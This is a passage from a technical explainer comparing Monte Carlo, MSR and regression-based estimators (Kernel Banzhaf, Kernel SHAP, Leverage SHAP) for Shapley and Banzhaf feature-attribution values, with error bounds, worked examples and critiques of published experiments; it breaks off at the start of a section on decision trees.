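The estimate for B is negative, although B never lowers v. The sample includes {B}, which is worth 0, but not the empty coalition, which is also worth 0 and would have balanced it. Simple Monte Carlo can't produce a negative estimate here, because it always compares a coalition with the same coalition plus B. MSR compares two groups of different coalitions, so chance differences in the other features affect the result.

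Whether reuse is worth this drawback depends on the feature. With many draws, the variance of the simple Monte Carlo estimate in this game is about 0.54/m for A, 0.09/m for B and 0.77/m for C and D. For MSR it is between 0.22/m and 0.24/m for all four. MSR is clearly better for A, C and D, but worse for B, whose marginal contributions vary little. Having more features favours MSR, because simple Monte Carlo has to divide its budget among all of them.

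The method relies on the coin toss for i being independent of the tosses for the other features, so that the two groups differ systematically only in whether i is present. This fails if coalitions of every size are drawn equally often, as the Shapley value's weighting suggests, because coalitions that contain i then tend to contain more of the other features too. Some Shapley estimators are better than permutation sampling, but they reuse evaluations in other ways.

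### How the error shrinks

The standard bounds assume that v lies between 0 and 1. Marginal contributions then lie between −1 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded draws can stray from its expected value, gives for one feature after r draws

$$\Pr\big[|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon\big]\le 2e^{-r\varepsilon^2/2}$$

The bound covers all n features at once if their failure probabilities sum to at most δ, which takes r = (2/ε²) ln(2n/δ) draws per feature. Each draw takes two evaluations, so simple Monte Carlo needs (4n/ε²) ln(2n/δ) evaluations in total. The constant in Wang and Jia's proof is smaller because they apply the inequality as if the marginal contributions spanned a range of 1 instead of 2, but the order of growth is the same.

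MSR needs a longer proof because the sizes of its two groups are also random. Wang and Jia first show that each group very probably contains close to m/2 coalitions. They then apply Hoeffding's inequality to an estimator that divides by exactly m/2, and combine the two errors. The probability that any feature's estimate is off by ε or more is at most $5n\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/32}$, so on the order of (1/ε²) log(n/δ) evaluations are enough to keep it below δ. The number of features now matters only through the logarithm.

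| Error to keep below ε | Simple Monte Carlo | MSR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest error of any feature | $\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$ | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$ |
| Square root of the total squared error | $\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$ | $\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$ |

The bottom row is stricter because small errors add up. If each of 100 features is off by 0.01, the largest error is 0.01, but the square root of the total squared error is 0.1. To guarantee that this square root stays below ε, these proofs bound each feature's error below ε/√n, which takes n times as many evaluations.

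Confusing the largest error with the total error can create or hide a factor of n. The simple Monte Carlo bound on the largest error is the same expression as the MSR bound on the total error, and Yu's lecture shows both on one slide. A reader who missed the difference in measures would conclude that MSR saves nothing. The opposite mistake is to compare a Shapley bound on the total error with a Banzhaf bound on the largest error and credit the whole difference to the Banzhaf value.

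Recent work has closed the gap between Shapley and Banzhaf values in the number of evaluations needed to bound the total error. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) give an estimator that needs order (n/ε²) log(1/δ) evaluations for either value. They point out that the log n in earlier bounds came from adding up failure probabilities feature by feature, and they remove it with an inequality that treats the n errors as one vector. Their argument gives a bound of (16n/ε²) ln(2/δ) evaluations for the version of MSR with fixed divisors. With 50 features and δ = 0.05, this is less than a quarter of Wang and Jia's bound for MSR.

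All of these bounds count evaluations of v(S), and one evaluation can take many model runs because, under the marginal expectation, v(S) is an average over a background dataset. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, note that K coalitions and a background of K rows take on the order of K² model runs, while the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt K$. They instead draw one random background row with each coalition, which achieves the same rate of convergence with on the order of K runs. They prove this for a wide class of values, extending earlier work on Shapley values. Hoeffding's inequality requires only bounded, independent, unbiased draws, so with this joint sampling the bounds for simple Monte Carlo and MSR hold with model runs in place of evaluations.

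### From small errors to the top k features

Finding the k most important features doesn't require exact values. Suppose the k-th highest value exceeds the next one by more than ε. If every estimate is off by less than ε/2, the errors can close the gap between a feature in the top k and one outside it by less than ε, so the two can't change places and the estimated top k is correct. This holds for any k. The same argument works for ranking by absolute value, because taking absolute values never increases an error.

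Chhablani, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks*, turn this argument into explicit numbers. Their players are the edges of a graph, but the proofs apply to any players. With probability at least 1 − δ, all pairs whose values differ by more than ε are in the right order after

$$\frac{4n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\ \text{ evaluations (simple Monte Carlo)},\qquad \frac{128}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{5n}{\delta}\ \text{ evaluations (MSR)}$$

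With 50 features, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 152,000 evaluations for simple Monte Carlo and 109,000 for MSR. The saving is much smaller than the factor of 50 that the orders of growth suggest, because the constant factor is 128 in MSR's bound and only 4 in simple Monte Carlo's. At this δ, MSR's bound is smaller only above 36 features.

However, neither constant reliably indicates the real difference. The 4n assumes that marginal contributions span a range of 1, which is true if adding a feature never lowers v. If adding a feature can lower v, the range is 2 and the correct expression is (16n/ε²) ln(2n/δ), about 608,000 evaluations in the example. MSR's bound is then smaller for 10 or more features, and 10 features have only 1,024 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all.

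The constant 128 is also much larger than necessary. The estimator that divides by exactly m/2 avoids the problem of random group sizes. If we also subtract 1/2 from every v(S), which leaves the Banzhaf values unchanged, Hoeffding's inequality gives (8/ε²) ln(2n/δ), or about 6,100 evaluations. The same argument applied to permutation sampling for Shapley values gives (8n/ε²) ln(2n/δ), counting n evaluations per shuffle.

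| Guarantee for n = 50, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 | Features can lower v | Features never lower v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple Monte Carlo, either value | 608,000 | 152,000 |
| Permutation sampling, Shapley | 304,000 | 76,000 |
| MSR, Banzhaf | 109,000 | 109,000 |
| MSR with fixed divisors and v − 1/2, Banzhaf | 6,100 | 6,100 |

When features never lower v, permutation sampling has a better guarantee than the one Chhablani and colleagues state for MSR, but a much worse one than the variant in the last row. The large guaranteed saving therefore exists, although it is not apparent from the published constants. In practice, dividing by the actual group sizes is often still preferable. In the run with eight coalitions, C appears in only three, and dividing by the actual group sizes gives an estimate of 0.15 for it. Dividing by four instead gives −0.15, or 0.10 if 1/2 is subtracted first. Li and colleagues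 observe that estimators like MSR can do significantly better in experiments than their unbiased counterparts, despite having worse proven bounds.

These are all worst-case guarantees, and most models need far fewer evaluations. For 16 features, MSR's published bound at the same ε and δ is about 94,000 evaluations, more than the 65,536 possible coalitions.

The larger problem is that the comparison uses the same ε for both values, while the gap between features depends on the value used. In the four-feature game, C and D are the top two under both values, but they lead the next feature by 0.04 under Shapley and 0.03 under Banzhaf. Since the bounds grow with 1/ε², the smaller gap requires 1.8 times as many evaluations.

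The difference can be far greater than this. If ten features have an effect only jointly, each gets 1/10 of it under Shapley but 1/512 under Banzhaf. Because of this smaller gap between each of them and an irrelevant feature, Banzhaf needs about 2,600 times as many evaluations to tell the two apart, which outweighs a saving of a factor of n. In a majority vote among 101 people, however, each voter has a Banzhaf value of about 0.08 and a Shapley value of about 0.01, so the larger Banzhaf gap between a voter and someone without a vote reduces the number of evaluations needed by a factor of about 65.

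Chhablani and colleagues conclude that computing Shapley values takes more evaluations than computing Banzhaf values, by a factor of order n. Their lemmas show only that, at the same gap, their bound for simple Monte Carlo grows faster by that factor than their bound for MSR. This doesn't establish that Shapley values are themselves harder to estimate, because another estimator might need fewer evaluations than simple Monte Carlo.

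### How few evaluations could be enough?

To show that a value is hard to estimate, one needs a lower bound, which limits every possible estimator. Wang and Jia prove one for Banzhaf values. They consider a feature that is either irrelevant or matters in only a small fraction 2ε of the coalitions of the other features, scattered at random, where it raises v from 0 to 1. Its Banzhaf value is 0 in one case and 2ε in the other, so an estimator with an error below ε has to tell the two cases apart. It can only do so by hitting one of the affected coalitions, and each evaluation does so with probability at most 2ε. For a failure probability of at most δ, this requires

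$$m\ge\frac{1-2\delta}{2\varepsilon}$$

which is of order 1/ε. Wang and Jia describe MSR as close to optimal, since its bound exceeds this one by only a factor of 1/ε, apart from logarithms. In actual numbers the distance is large. For an error of 0.1 with δ = 0.05, the lower bound is five evaluations, while MSR's guarantee for 50 features is about 27,000.

The lower bound is probably the weaker of the two. The feature in the proof is unusually easy to recognise, because a single affected coalition is enough to identify it. Detecting a feature that raises v in slightly more coalitions than it lowers v is more like detecting a slightly biased coin, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses for a bias of ε. Yu also considers the 1/ε² dependence likely to be optimal for a related reuse estimator. If so, MSR's dependence on ε can't be improved much. But this lower bound applies only to Banzhaf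 values, so it doesn't establish that Shapley values need more evaluations.

### The convergence tests

Wang and Jia tested MSR in two data valuation experiments. In the smaller one, the players were 10 synthetic training points for a logistic regression, few enough to compute the exact Banzhaf values, and training involved no randomness. For the one data point they plotted, MSR's error fell much faster than simple Monte Carlo's and varied less over five runs. This confirms that MSR is the better estimator of Banzhaf values in that setting, but the experiment did not include Shapley values.

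The larger experiment compared the two values, using 500 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as the players. Each evaluation required training a small neural network on a subset of the images. Computing exact values was infeasible, and the two values have different scales, so Wang and Jia compared rankings. After each new batch of 1,000 samples, they computed the Relative Spearman Index, which is the Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after the batch. It is 1 if the order is unchanged and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. By this measure, MSR converged much faster than two Shapley estimators: permutation sampling and an improved version of group testing.

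The index measures whether a ranking has stopped changing, not whether it is correct. An estimator that always returned the same arbitrary order would score a perfect 1. The index also rises automatically as samples accumulate, because consecutive estimates share most of their data. Even if the estimates were only averaged noise, the rankings after 9,000 and 10,000 samples would have a correlation of about 0.94.

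A difference between estimators at the same number of samples gives some information, because a ranking settles sooner when the true values are far apart relative to the estimator's error. Either a more accurate estimator or a value that spreads the players more widely can produce this effect, and the MNIST test can't distinguish between the two. Training in that test was also random, so the results partly reflect how sensitive each value is to evaluation noise. A test of accuracy would need exact values for both rankings, which are available for small games or for models with a suitable structure.

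### Spending evaluations where the ranking is in doubt

The estimators so far treat all features alike, although most features are usually far from the boundary between the top k and the rest. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) argue in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* that precise estimates for clearly unimportant features are wasteful, and that an algorithm should concentrate on features that could still fall on either side of that boundary.

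Finding the k most important features can be treated as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each feature is a machine, and each play returns one of the feature's marginal contributions, drawn according to the Shapley weights. Existing algorithms differ in how they choose the next feature to sample. Successive Accepts and Rejects works in phases and stops sampling a feature once it is reliably predictable whether that feature belongs in the top k. SHAP@K keeps a confidence interval for every feature. In each round, it samples one feature from the current top k and one from outside it, choosing the pair whose intervals overlap most.

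Kolpaczki and colleagues add that a good top-k method should make the features' errors similar. If two estimates are too high by the same amount, their order is still right. The usual mean squared error doesn't measure this similarity, because it depends only on the variance of each feature's own estimate, while the order of two features depends on the variance of the difference between their estimates.

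In the four-feature game, finding the top two features by Shapley value means separating C and D from A, which is 0.04 behind. One method draws separate coalitions for C and A and takes the difference between their marginal contributions, which has a variance of 0.176 and takes four evaluations. Another draws a single coalition S from the subsets of {B, D} and subtracts v(S ∪ {A}) from v(S ∪ {C}). This difference is 0.24 when S is {B} and zero otherwise. Its average under the Shapley weights is also 0.04, but its variance is only 0.008, and it takes two evaluations.

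Their method, Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling, uses such correlated observations, and two extensions combine it with the bandit approach. In their experiments, the estimators that best approximated all Shapley values weren't necessarily the best at finding the top k, or vice versa. Mean squared error is therefore an unreliable guide for choosing an estimator when only the most important features are needed.

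Adaptive sampling could also be used for Banzhaf values, since they too are averages of marginal contributions that one can sample, but it helps less if the analyst already uses MSR. Dropping a settled feature from simple Monte Carlo saves all the evaluations that feature would have used, whereas dropping it from MSR saves none, because the remaining features need the same evaluations. If 45 of 50 features are settled early, an adaptive Shapley method samples only the other five from then on, so MSR loses much of its advantage from sharing evaluations among all 50.

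## Does the saving come from the Banzhaf value or from the estimator?

The claim that Shapley values need n times as many evaluations as Banzhaf values comes from comparing an upper bound for simple Monte Carlo with one for MSR, the Banzhaf estimator that uses each evaluation for every feature. The factor of n disappears if some Shapley estimator can also use each evaluation for every feature.

### Sharing evaluations among Shapley values

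Wang and Jia argue that only the Banzhaf value has an efficient MSR estimator. MSR needs a single distribution of coalitions under which the value of feature i is the mean of v over coalitions that contain i minus its mean over those that don't. They prove that no such distribution exists for the Shapley value.

Suppose such a distribution existed. Among the coalitions with i, each one of size s would need to have probability $p_{s-1}$, its weight in the semivalue formula. Among the coalitions without i, each one of size s would need probability $p_s$. Now take a coalition of size s that contains feature j but not feature i, and calculate its overall probability in both ways:

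$$p_{s-1}\,\Pr[j\text{ is in}]=p_s\,\Pr[i\text{ is out}]$$

The two probabilities in this equation do not depend on s, so the ratio $p_s/p_{s-1}$ must be the same for every size from 1 to n − 1. For the Shapley value the ratio is s/(n − s), which rises from 1/(n − 1) to n − 1. In the four-feature game, no distribution can satisfy the equation for both {D} and {B, C, D}, because A would have to be out three times as often as D is in for the first coalition, but only a third as often for the second.

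The Banzhaf value passes this test because its ratio is always 1. Any semivalue in which the other features join independently with some fixed probability t also passes, because its ratio is always t/(1 − t). An analyst can sample for it by flipping a biased coin for each of the other features. Wang and Jia's proof allows for such geometric weights, and they say the Banzhaf value is the only known data valuation method that has them.

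The theorem is correct, but it excludes only a single difference between two plain means. The Shapley value is an average of n such differences, one for each coalition size:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}}=\frac1n\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{|S|=s+1,\ i\in S}v(S)\;-\operatorname*{mean}_{|S|=s,\ i\notin S}v(S)\Big]$$

An analyst can therefore group one sample of coalitions by size and by whether they contain i, so that every evaluation falls into some group for every feature. Suppose the sample is the eight coalitions from the MSR example plus the empty coalition, the full one and {B, C, D}. For A, the differences at sizes 0 to 3 are 0.60, 0.30, 0 and 0. Their average gives an estimate of 0.225, while the exact Shapley value is 0.20. The same eleven evaluations also go into the estimates for B, C and D, although some of their groups are empty and need more coalitions.

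The other way to share evaluations is to weight them. Wang and Jia consider drawing coalitions by coin toss and multiplying each v(S) by a factor that corrects for the Shapley weights, but they reject this as numerically unstable. With 50 features, the factor for the empty coalition is about $10^{13}$, and coin tosses practically never produce that coalition. The trouble comes from the coin tosses, however. As Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, explain, MSR extends to every semivalue and to any distribution D that gives a positive probability to each coalition that matters:

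$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{v(S_j)}{D(S_j)}\times\begin{cases}\;\;\,p_{|S_j|-1}&\text{if }i\in S_j\\-p_{|S_j|}&\text{if }i\notin S_j\end{cases}$$

The estimate is unbiased, and every evaluation counts towards every feature. What remains is to choose D so that no evaluation gets an enormous factor. For the Shapley value, one can evaluate the empty and full coalitions separately, and draw each other size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), which favours very small and very large coalitions. Substituting this into the formula gives

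$$\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}}=\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{n}+\mathbb E\left[2H\,v(S)\times\begin{cases}(n-s)/n&\text{if }i\in S\\-s/n&\text{if }i\notin S\end{cases}\right],\qquad H=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}$$

With 50 features, the largest factor is about 9 instead of $10^{13}$. Subtracting 1/2 from v changes no attribution. If v lies between 0 and 1, the variance of one draw after this shift is at most about H/2, compared with at most 1 for the corresponding version of MSR. H grows only like the logarithm of n, so the gap between the two values grows logarithmically.

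Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but also uses the variance, turns this into a guarantee. The table gives the number of evaluations needed for a 95% probability of correctly ordering all pairs of features whose values differ by more than 0.1. The middle row is calculated from the formula above and is not a published figure.

| Estimator | 50 features | 500 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
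| Permutation sampling, Shapley | 304,000 | 3,960,000 |
| Weighted reuse, Shapley | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| MSR with fixed divisors and v − 1/2, Banzhaf | 6,100 | 7,900 |

For 500 features, permutation sampling needs 500 times as many evaluations as MSR, but Shapley values with weighted reuse need only 3.5 times as many. Nearly all of the n-fold saving therefore comes from the estimator. The comparison assumes a gap of 0.1 between two features for both values, but the real gap can be larger under either one.

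*One Sample Fits All* (Li, 2024) takes sharing further by using one sample for all semivalues. The sample is used to estimate intermediate terms, which can then be converted into any semivalue without large multipliers. According to Li, this estimator has the best time complexity so far when averaged over all semivalues, and it converges fastest on the Beta Shapley values, including the Shapley value, in theory and in experiments. An analyst who uses it can run the evaluations before choosing between Shapley and Banzhaf values.

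### Why MSR can lose to simple Monte Carlo

Reusing samples does not guarantee accuracy, even for Banzhaf values. Liu and colleagues compared Banzhaf estimators on eight datasets with 8 to 241 features, on subjects including diabetes, bank marketing and Android malware. On each dataset they trained a boosted ensemble of 100 trees of depth at most four, so that they could compute the exact Banzhaf values with an algorithm for trees. Comparing estimates with exact values avoids the weakness of Wang and Jia's test on handwritten digits, which measured only whether a ranking had stopped changing.

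With a budget of m = 20n evaluations, MSR had a larger median error than simple Monte Carlo on every dataset. On NHANES, the health survey with 79 features, the relative squared error was 0.0496 for MSR and 0.0019 for simple Monte Carlo. This measure is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared exact values. MSR's error was about 26 times as large, although it used each evaluation for every feature.

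Liu and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of MSR. Its error depends on the size of v(S), while the error of simple Monte Carlo depends on the difference between v(S with i) and v(S), which is usually much smaller. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, predicts the size of the effect. Suppose v is additive, so that each feature j adds a fixed amount $a_j$ to any coalition:

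$$v(S)=c+\sum_{j\in S}a_j$$

The Banzhaf value of feature i is then $a_i$, and so is its Shapley value. Simple Monte Carlo finds it exactly from a single pair of coalitions, because everything except $a_i$ cancels in the difference. MSR instead compares two groups of about m/2 coalitions, and each of the other features is in slightly more of the coalitions in one group than in the other. The share of a group that contains feature j has variance 1/(2m), so the difference between the two shares has variance 1/m. Each of the other features therefore adds $a_j^2/m$ to the expected squared error for i. Summing over all i gives

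$$\frac{\mathbb E\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2}{\sum_i\phi_i^2}\approx\frac{n-1}{m}$$

At m = 20n, this is about 0.05 for any large number of features. For NHANES, which has 79 features, it is 0.0494. The measured MSR error is 0.0496, about what a purely additive model would produce.

The result for simple Monte Carlo supports the same conclusion. A budget of 20n gives each feature ten pairs of coalitions, so an error of 0.0019 means the variances of the marginal contributions sum to only about 2% of the sum of the squared Banzhaf values. So a feature's contribution on NHANES hardly depends on which other features are present, which is plausible for such shallow trees.

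The same kind of calculation indicates that, if the only interactions are between pairs of features, MSR has the smaller total error when these interactions account for more than about a quarter of the variance of v over all coalitions. A smaller share is enough when the interactions involve more features. In the four-feature game the share is 46%, and MSR has the smaller total error there. Differences in this share may also reconcile the results of Liu and colleagues with Wang and Jia's experiment on ten training points, in which MSR converged faster than simple Monte Carlo. The accuracy of a classifier trained on a handful of points is probably far from additive, since a second example of the same kind adds much less than the first.

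### Kernel Banzhaf

Kernel Banzhaf, which Liu and colleagues propose in the same paper, keeps the reuse of MSR but removes most of this variance. It treats the Banzhaf values as the coefficients of a linear regression. Each coalition becomes a list of n numbers $z_1,\dots,z_n$, where $z_i$ is +1 if feature i is in the coalition and −1 if it is not. The regression then looks for coefficients $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for which

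$$v(z)\approx\tfrac12 z_1x_1+\tfrac12 z_2x_2+\dots+\tfrac12 z_nx_n$$

with the smallest total squared error over all $2^n$ coalitions. In matrix form, A has one row for each coalition, with entries of plus and minus one half, and b is the list of all values v(z).

The solution is exactly the vector of Banzhaf values, and the proof takes three steps. First, consider the product of two different columns of A. Features i and j have the same sign in half of all coalitions, which contribute +1/4 each, and opposite signs in the other half, which contribute −1/4 each, so the sum is zero. The product of a column with itself is $2^n/4$. Hence $A^\top A=2^{n-2}I$, where I is the identity matrix. Second, the standard formula for least squares becomes

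$$x=(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top b=\frac{1}{2^{n-2}}A^\top b$$

Third, entry i of this vector is

$$x_i=\frac1{2^{n-1}}\sum_z z_i\,v(z)=\frac1{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

which is the Banzhaf value. Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman published a similar regression in 1992 for voting games, where v is 0 or 1 and never falls when a player joins. Liu and colleagues believe they are the first to prove the connection for arbitrary v.

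Kernel Banzhaf draws m coalitions at random and solves the regression for those rows alone. The version of MSR that divides by m/2 uses the same data, but it replaces the inner products between the sampled columns with their averages over all coalitions, which are zero for any two different features. Kernel Banzhaf uses the sample's actual inner products. If B and C happen to appear together unusually often in the sample, MSR attributes part of C's effect to B, while the regression separates the two.

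The algorithm also draws coalitions in pairs, evaluating each coalition together with its complement, which contains the features that the first one lacks. The two rows have opposite signs, so the regression depends only on the difference v(z) − v(−z), and anything that is the same for a coalition and its complement cancels. This removes the average of v and the effects of interactions between two features, except for the part of those effects that counts toward the Banzhaf values. If a model has no interactions among three or more features, Kernel Banzhaf therefore returns the exact values once the sample contains n linearly independent pairs, which can take as few as 2n evaluations.

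The four-feature game does have three-way interactions, so some error remains. Suppose the sample consists of these four pairs:

| Coalition and complement | Difference in v | Equation for the coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {A, B, C, D} and the empty coalition | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 | $x_A+x_B+x_C+x_D=0.84$ |
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 | $x_A+x_B-x_C-x_D=0$ |
| {A, C} and {B, D} | 0.60 − 0.84 = −0.24 | $x_A-x_B+x_C-x_D=-0.24$ |
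| {A, D} and {B, C} | 0.60 − 0.84 = −0.24 | $x_A-x_B-x_C+x_D=-0.24$ |

Solving the equations gives 0.09 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.21 each for C and D. The values for C and D are exactly right, but A should be 0.15 and B 0.18. The eight coalitions left out of this sample give errors of the same size in the opposite direction, so using all 16 gives the exact values.

Solving the regression takes on the order of mn² steps, in addition to the m evaluations of v. Even for a shallow neural network with about n units per layer, a single evaluation takes on the order of n² steps, so evaluating v usually takes most of the time. Liu and colleagues measured similar running times for Kernel Banzhaf, MSR and simple Monte Carlo at equal m.

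Their guarantee measures error relative to the size of the Banzhaf values. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|_2^2\le\varepsilon\gamma\,\|\phi\|_2^2\quad\text{after order}\quad n\log\frac n\delta+\frac{n}{\delta\varepsilon}\ \text{evaluations},\qquad\gamma=\frac{\|A\phi-b\|_2^2}{\|A\phi\|_2^2}$$

where ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. The quantity γ compares what the best linear fit misses with what it captures. If the fit is perfect, γ is zero and the algorithm recovers the exact values. The number of evaluations can't fall below order n, since even a perfectly linear v has n unknown coefficients. Unlike the bounds for MSR, this one does not require v to lie between 0 and 1, so it covers models that predict prices or quantities. A small δ costs more, however. Reducing it from 0.05 to 0.005 multiplies the second term by ten, whereas δ enters the MSR bound only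 through a logarithm.

γ also makes the method look worse than it is. The regression has no constant term, so γ counts the average of v as part of what the fit misses, although pairing cancels that average. In the four-feature game γ is 11.4. Without the average of v it would be 0.86, and counting only the three-way interactions, which pairing can't cancel, it would be 0.18.

In the tests with 20n evaluations, Kernel Banzhaf had the smallest median error on all eight datasets. It also beat both older estimators on small neural networks, so its advantage is not limited to tree models. Liu and colleagues ran the neural network tests on the four datasets with at most 20 features, where they could compute exact values from all the coalitions.

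Which estimator ranks features better depends on whether an analyst needs only the most important features or all of them. For the top 20% of features, or the top seven in the small datasets, Kernel Banzhaf recovered the exact order at least as well as simple Monte Carlo on every dataset. When all features were ranked, simple Monte Carlo came first and Kernel Banzhaf second. Many features in these models have Banzhaf values close to zero. For these features, simple Monte Carlo gets a difference near zero every time, while Kernel Banzhaf's regression leaves them with some error from the more important features.

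### The same regression for Shapley values

Kernel Banzhaf is an adaptation of a Shapley estimator. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced Kernel SHAP in 2017, and it is now the most popular regression method for Shapley values. It rests on the fact that the Shapley values minimise

$$\sum_{S\ne\varnothing,N}\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\Big)^2$$

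among all coefficients that add up to v(N) − v(∅). Like Kernel Banzhaf, Kernel SHAP solves the regression on a sample of coalitions, and each evaluation counts towards every feature. Efficiency helps here, because two evaluations fix the sum of all the attributions. Witter and colleagues note that regressions for semivalues without efficiency generally have to estimate this sum, which introduces another error. The Banzhaf value avoids the problem only because it has a simple regression of its own.

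Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter's Leverage SHAP (2024) samples coalitions according to their leverage scores, which measure how much each coalition's row can influence the solution of the regression. In the Banzhaf regression every row has the same leverage score, $n/2^n$, so tossing a coin for each feature is already the right way to sample. In the Shapley regression the score is $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$, so Leverage SHAP draws every size from 1 to n − 1 equally often. Kernel SHAP draws coalitions in proportion to the regression weights. With 100 features, it takes nearly a fifth of its sample from sizes 1 and 99, compared with 2% under leverage scores.

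Pairing also works for Shapley values. If a model has no interactions among three or more features, the best additive fit has the same error for a coalition and its complement, so the errors cancel when the two are paired. Paired Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP then return exact values as soon as the sample determines all the coefficients. For such models, Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical, and both take about 2n evaluations at best.

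The four-feature game lets us compare Banzhaf and Shapley values with the same v, the same m and the same type of estimator. The table shows m times the variance of each estimate, for large m and sampling with replacement. The last two columns follow from the formulas above and are not published results.

| Feature | Simple Monte Carlo, Banzhaf | MSR, Banzhaf | Kernel Banzhaf | Paired Kernel SHAP, Shapley |
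| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.052 | 0.036 |
| C | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| D | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.052 | 0.041 |

Changing the estimator of the Banzhaf values reduces the variance by up to a factor of 15. Switching from Banzhaf to Shapley values with the same type of regression makes little difference, though the total variance is slightly lower for Shapley. To find the top two features, C and D, each method has to separate them from the third, B under Banzhaf and A under Shapley. Kernel Banzhaf needs about 1.5 times as many evaluations as paired Kernel SHAP to do this, because B is only 0.03 behind under Banzhaf, while A is 0.04 behind under Shapley. The comparison could be reversed in a game with different interactions.

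Liu and colleagues came closest to such a comparison on real data when they tested Kernel Banzhaf against Leverage SHAP and an optimised Kernel SHAP on their eight datasets. They divided each squared error by the squared size of the exact values, because Banzhaf and Shapley values have different scales. On the datasets with many features, Kernel Banzhaf had the lowest error at equal m, followed by Leverage SHAP and then Kernel SHAP, and the gap widened with the number of features. The Shapley methods did better on Diabetes, which has only eight features. These methods never draw the same coalition twice, which helps when the budget is close to the total of 256 coalitions. Avoiding repeats does not help Kernel Banzhaf until m reaches $2^n$.

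Liu and colleagues attribute Kernel Banzhaf's advantage on larger datasets to the condition number of the sampled regression. This number is 1 when the sample represents the full regression perfectly and rises as the sample represents it less well. It was lower for Kernel Banzhaf at every sample size they plotted. This would be a benefit of the Banzhaf weights themselves, because coin tosses give every row the same length and importance, while the Shapley regression combines coalitions of very different sizes.

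The test is not quite like for like, though. The exact Shapley values came from a version of Tree SHAP that fills in missing features from background data, while the exact Banzhaf values came from the rule that follows both branches whenever a tree splits on a missing feature. The two errors therefore seem to refer to different value functions, and the choice of v can matter more than the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf. The error measure also covers all features together, so it doesn't show which method finds the top k with fewer evaluations. Neither this paper nor the one by Witter and colleagues reports a test on real data that checks the top features under both values while keeping v, m and the type of estimator the same.

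### Regression as a correction

Regression can also provide a first guess that further evaluations correct, as in Regression MSR, the method of Witter and colleagues. The analyst fits a simpler function f to the sampled values of v, computes the semivalue of f exactly, and then uses weighted MSR to estimate the semivalue of the remainder, v − f. Because semivalues are linear, the semivalues of f and v − f add up to the semivalue of v. The variance depends on the squares of v(S) − f(S) instead of the squares of v(S), so a good fit removes most of the error that MSR makes on nearly additive models.

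The function f can be nonlinear, as long as its semivalues can be computed quickly. Witter and colleagues give a fast algorithm for computing any semivalue of a decision tree, so f can be a set of boosted trees even when the model being explained is a neural network. The method reduces exactly to Leverage SHAP when f is linear, the semivalue is the Shapley value, and the same coalitions are used for both fitting and correcting.

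Using the same coalitions to fit f and to estimate the correction causes bias, because f fits those coalitions too closely and the residual looks smaller than it is. To avoid this, the analyst can split the sample into k parts and, for each part, fit f on the other parts and compute the correction from the part held out. The average of the k results is unbiased.

The guarantee for this version covers every semivalue. It requires on the order of $k^2n/(\varepsilon\delta)$ evaluations, and the error depends on how well f fits v, with weights that differ between semivalues. Suppose f misses v by the same amount at every coalition size, the empty and full coalitions are evaluated exactly, and each value uses its best sampling distribution. The weighted error for Shapley is then at most π²/4, or about 2.5, times that for Banzhaf, for any number of features. A function f that fits mid-sized coalitions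 better than very small or very large ones would favour Banzhaf, and the reverse would favour Shapley.

Witter and colleagues tested their estimators on eight datasets with budgets from 10n to 640n evaluations. For Shapley values, their best results had 11 times lower error than permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP. For semivalues in general, the improvement over the best earlier estimator reached a factor of 390. All of these gains come from changing the estimator while keeping the value the same.

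The best estimator also depends on the budget. Regression MSR with linear f performed about as well as Leverage SHAP at every budget tested. With boosted trees, it did worse than Kernel SHAP at small budgets, because there was too little data to learn v, and generally better than Leverage SHAP at larger ones. For budgets of at most 5n, Witter and colleagues point to Proxy SPEX, a concurrent method that also fits boosted trees but keeps only their most influential terms. It does better than Kernel SHAP in that range, but has a bias that more evaluations do not remove.

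## How much faster are Banzhaf values on decision trees?

Algorithms can compute both values exactly on decision trees, so speed depends on the number of arithmetic steps, not the number of evaluations. Karczmarz and colleagues claim that Banzhaf values are faster to compute this way, with less rounding error. They use the same v for both values, so v cannot explain the difference.

### A tree as a sum over its leaves

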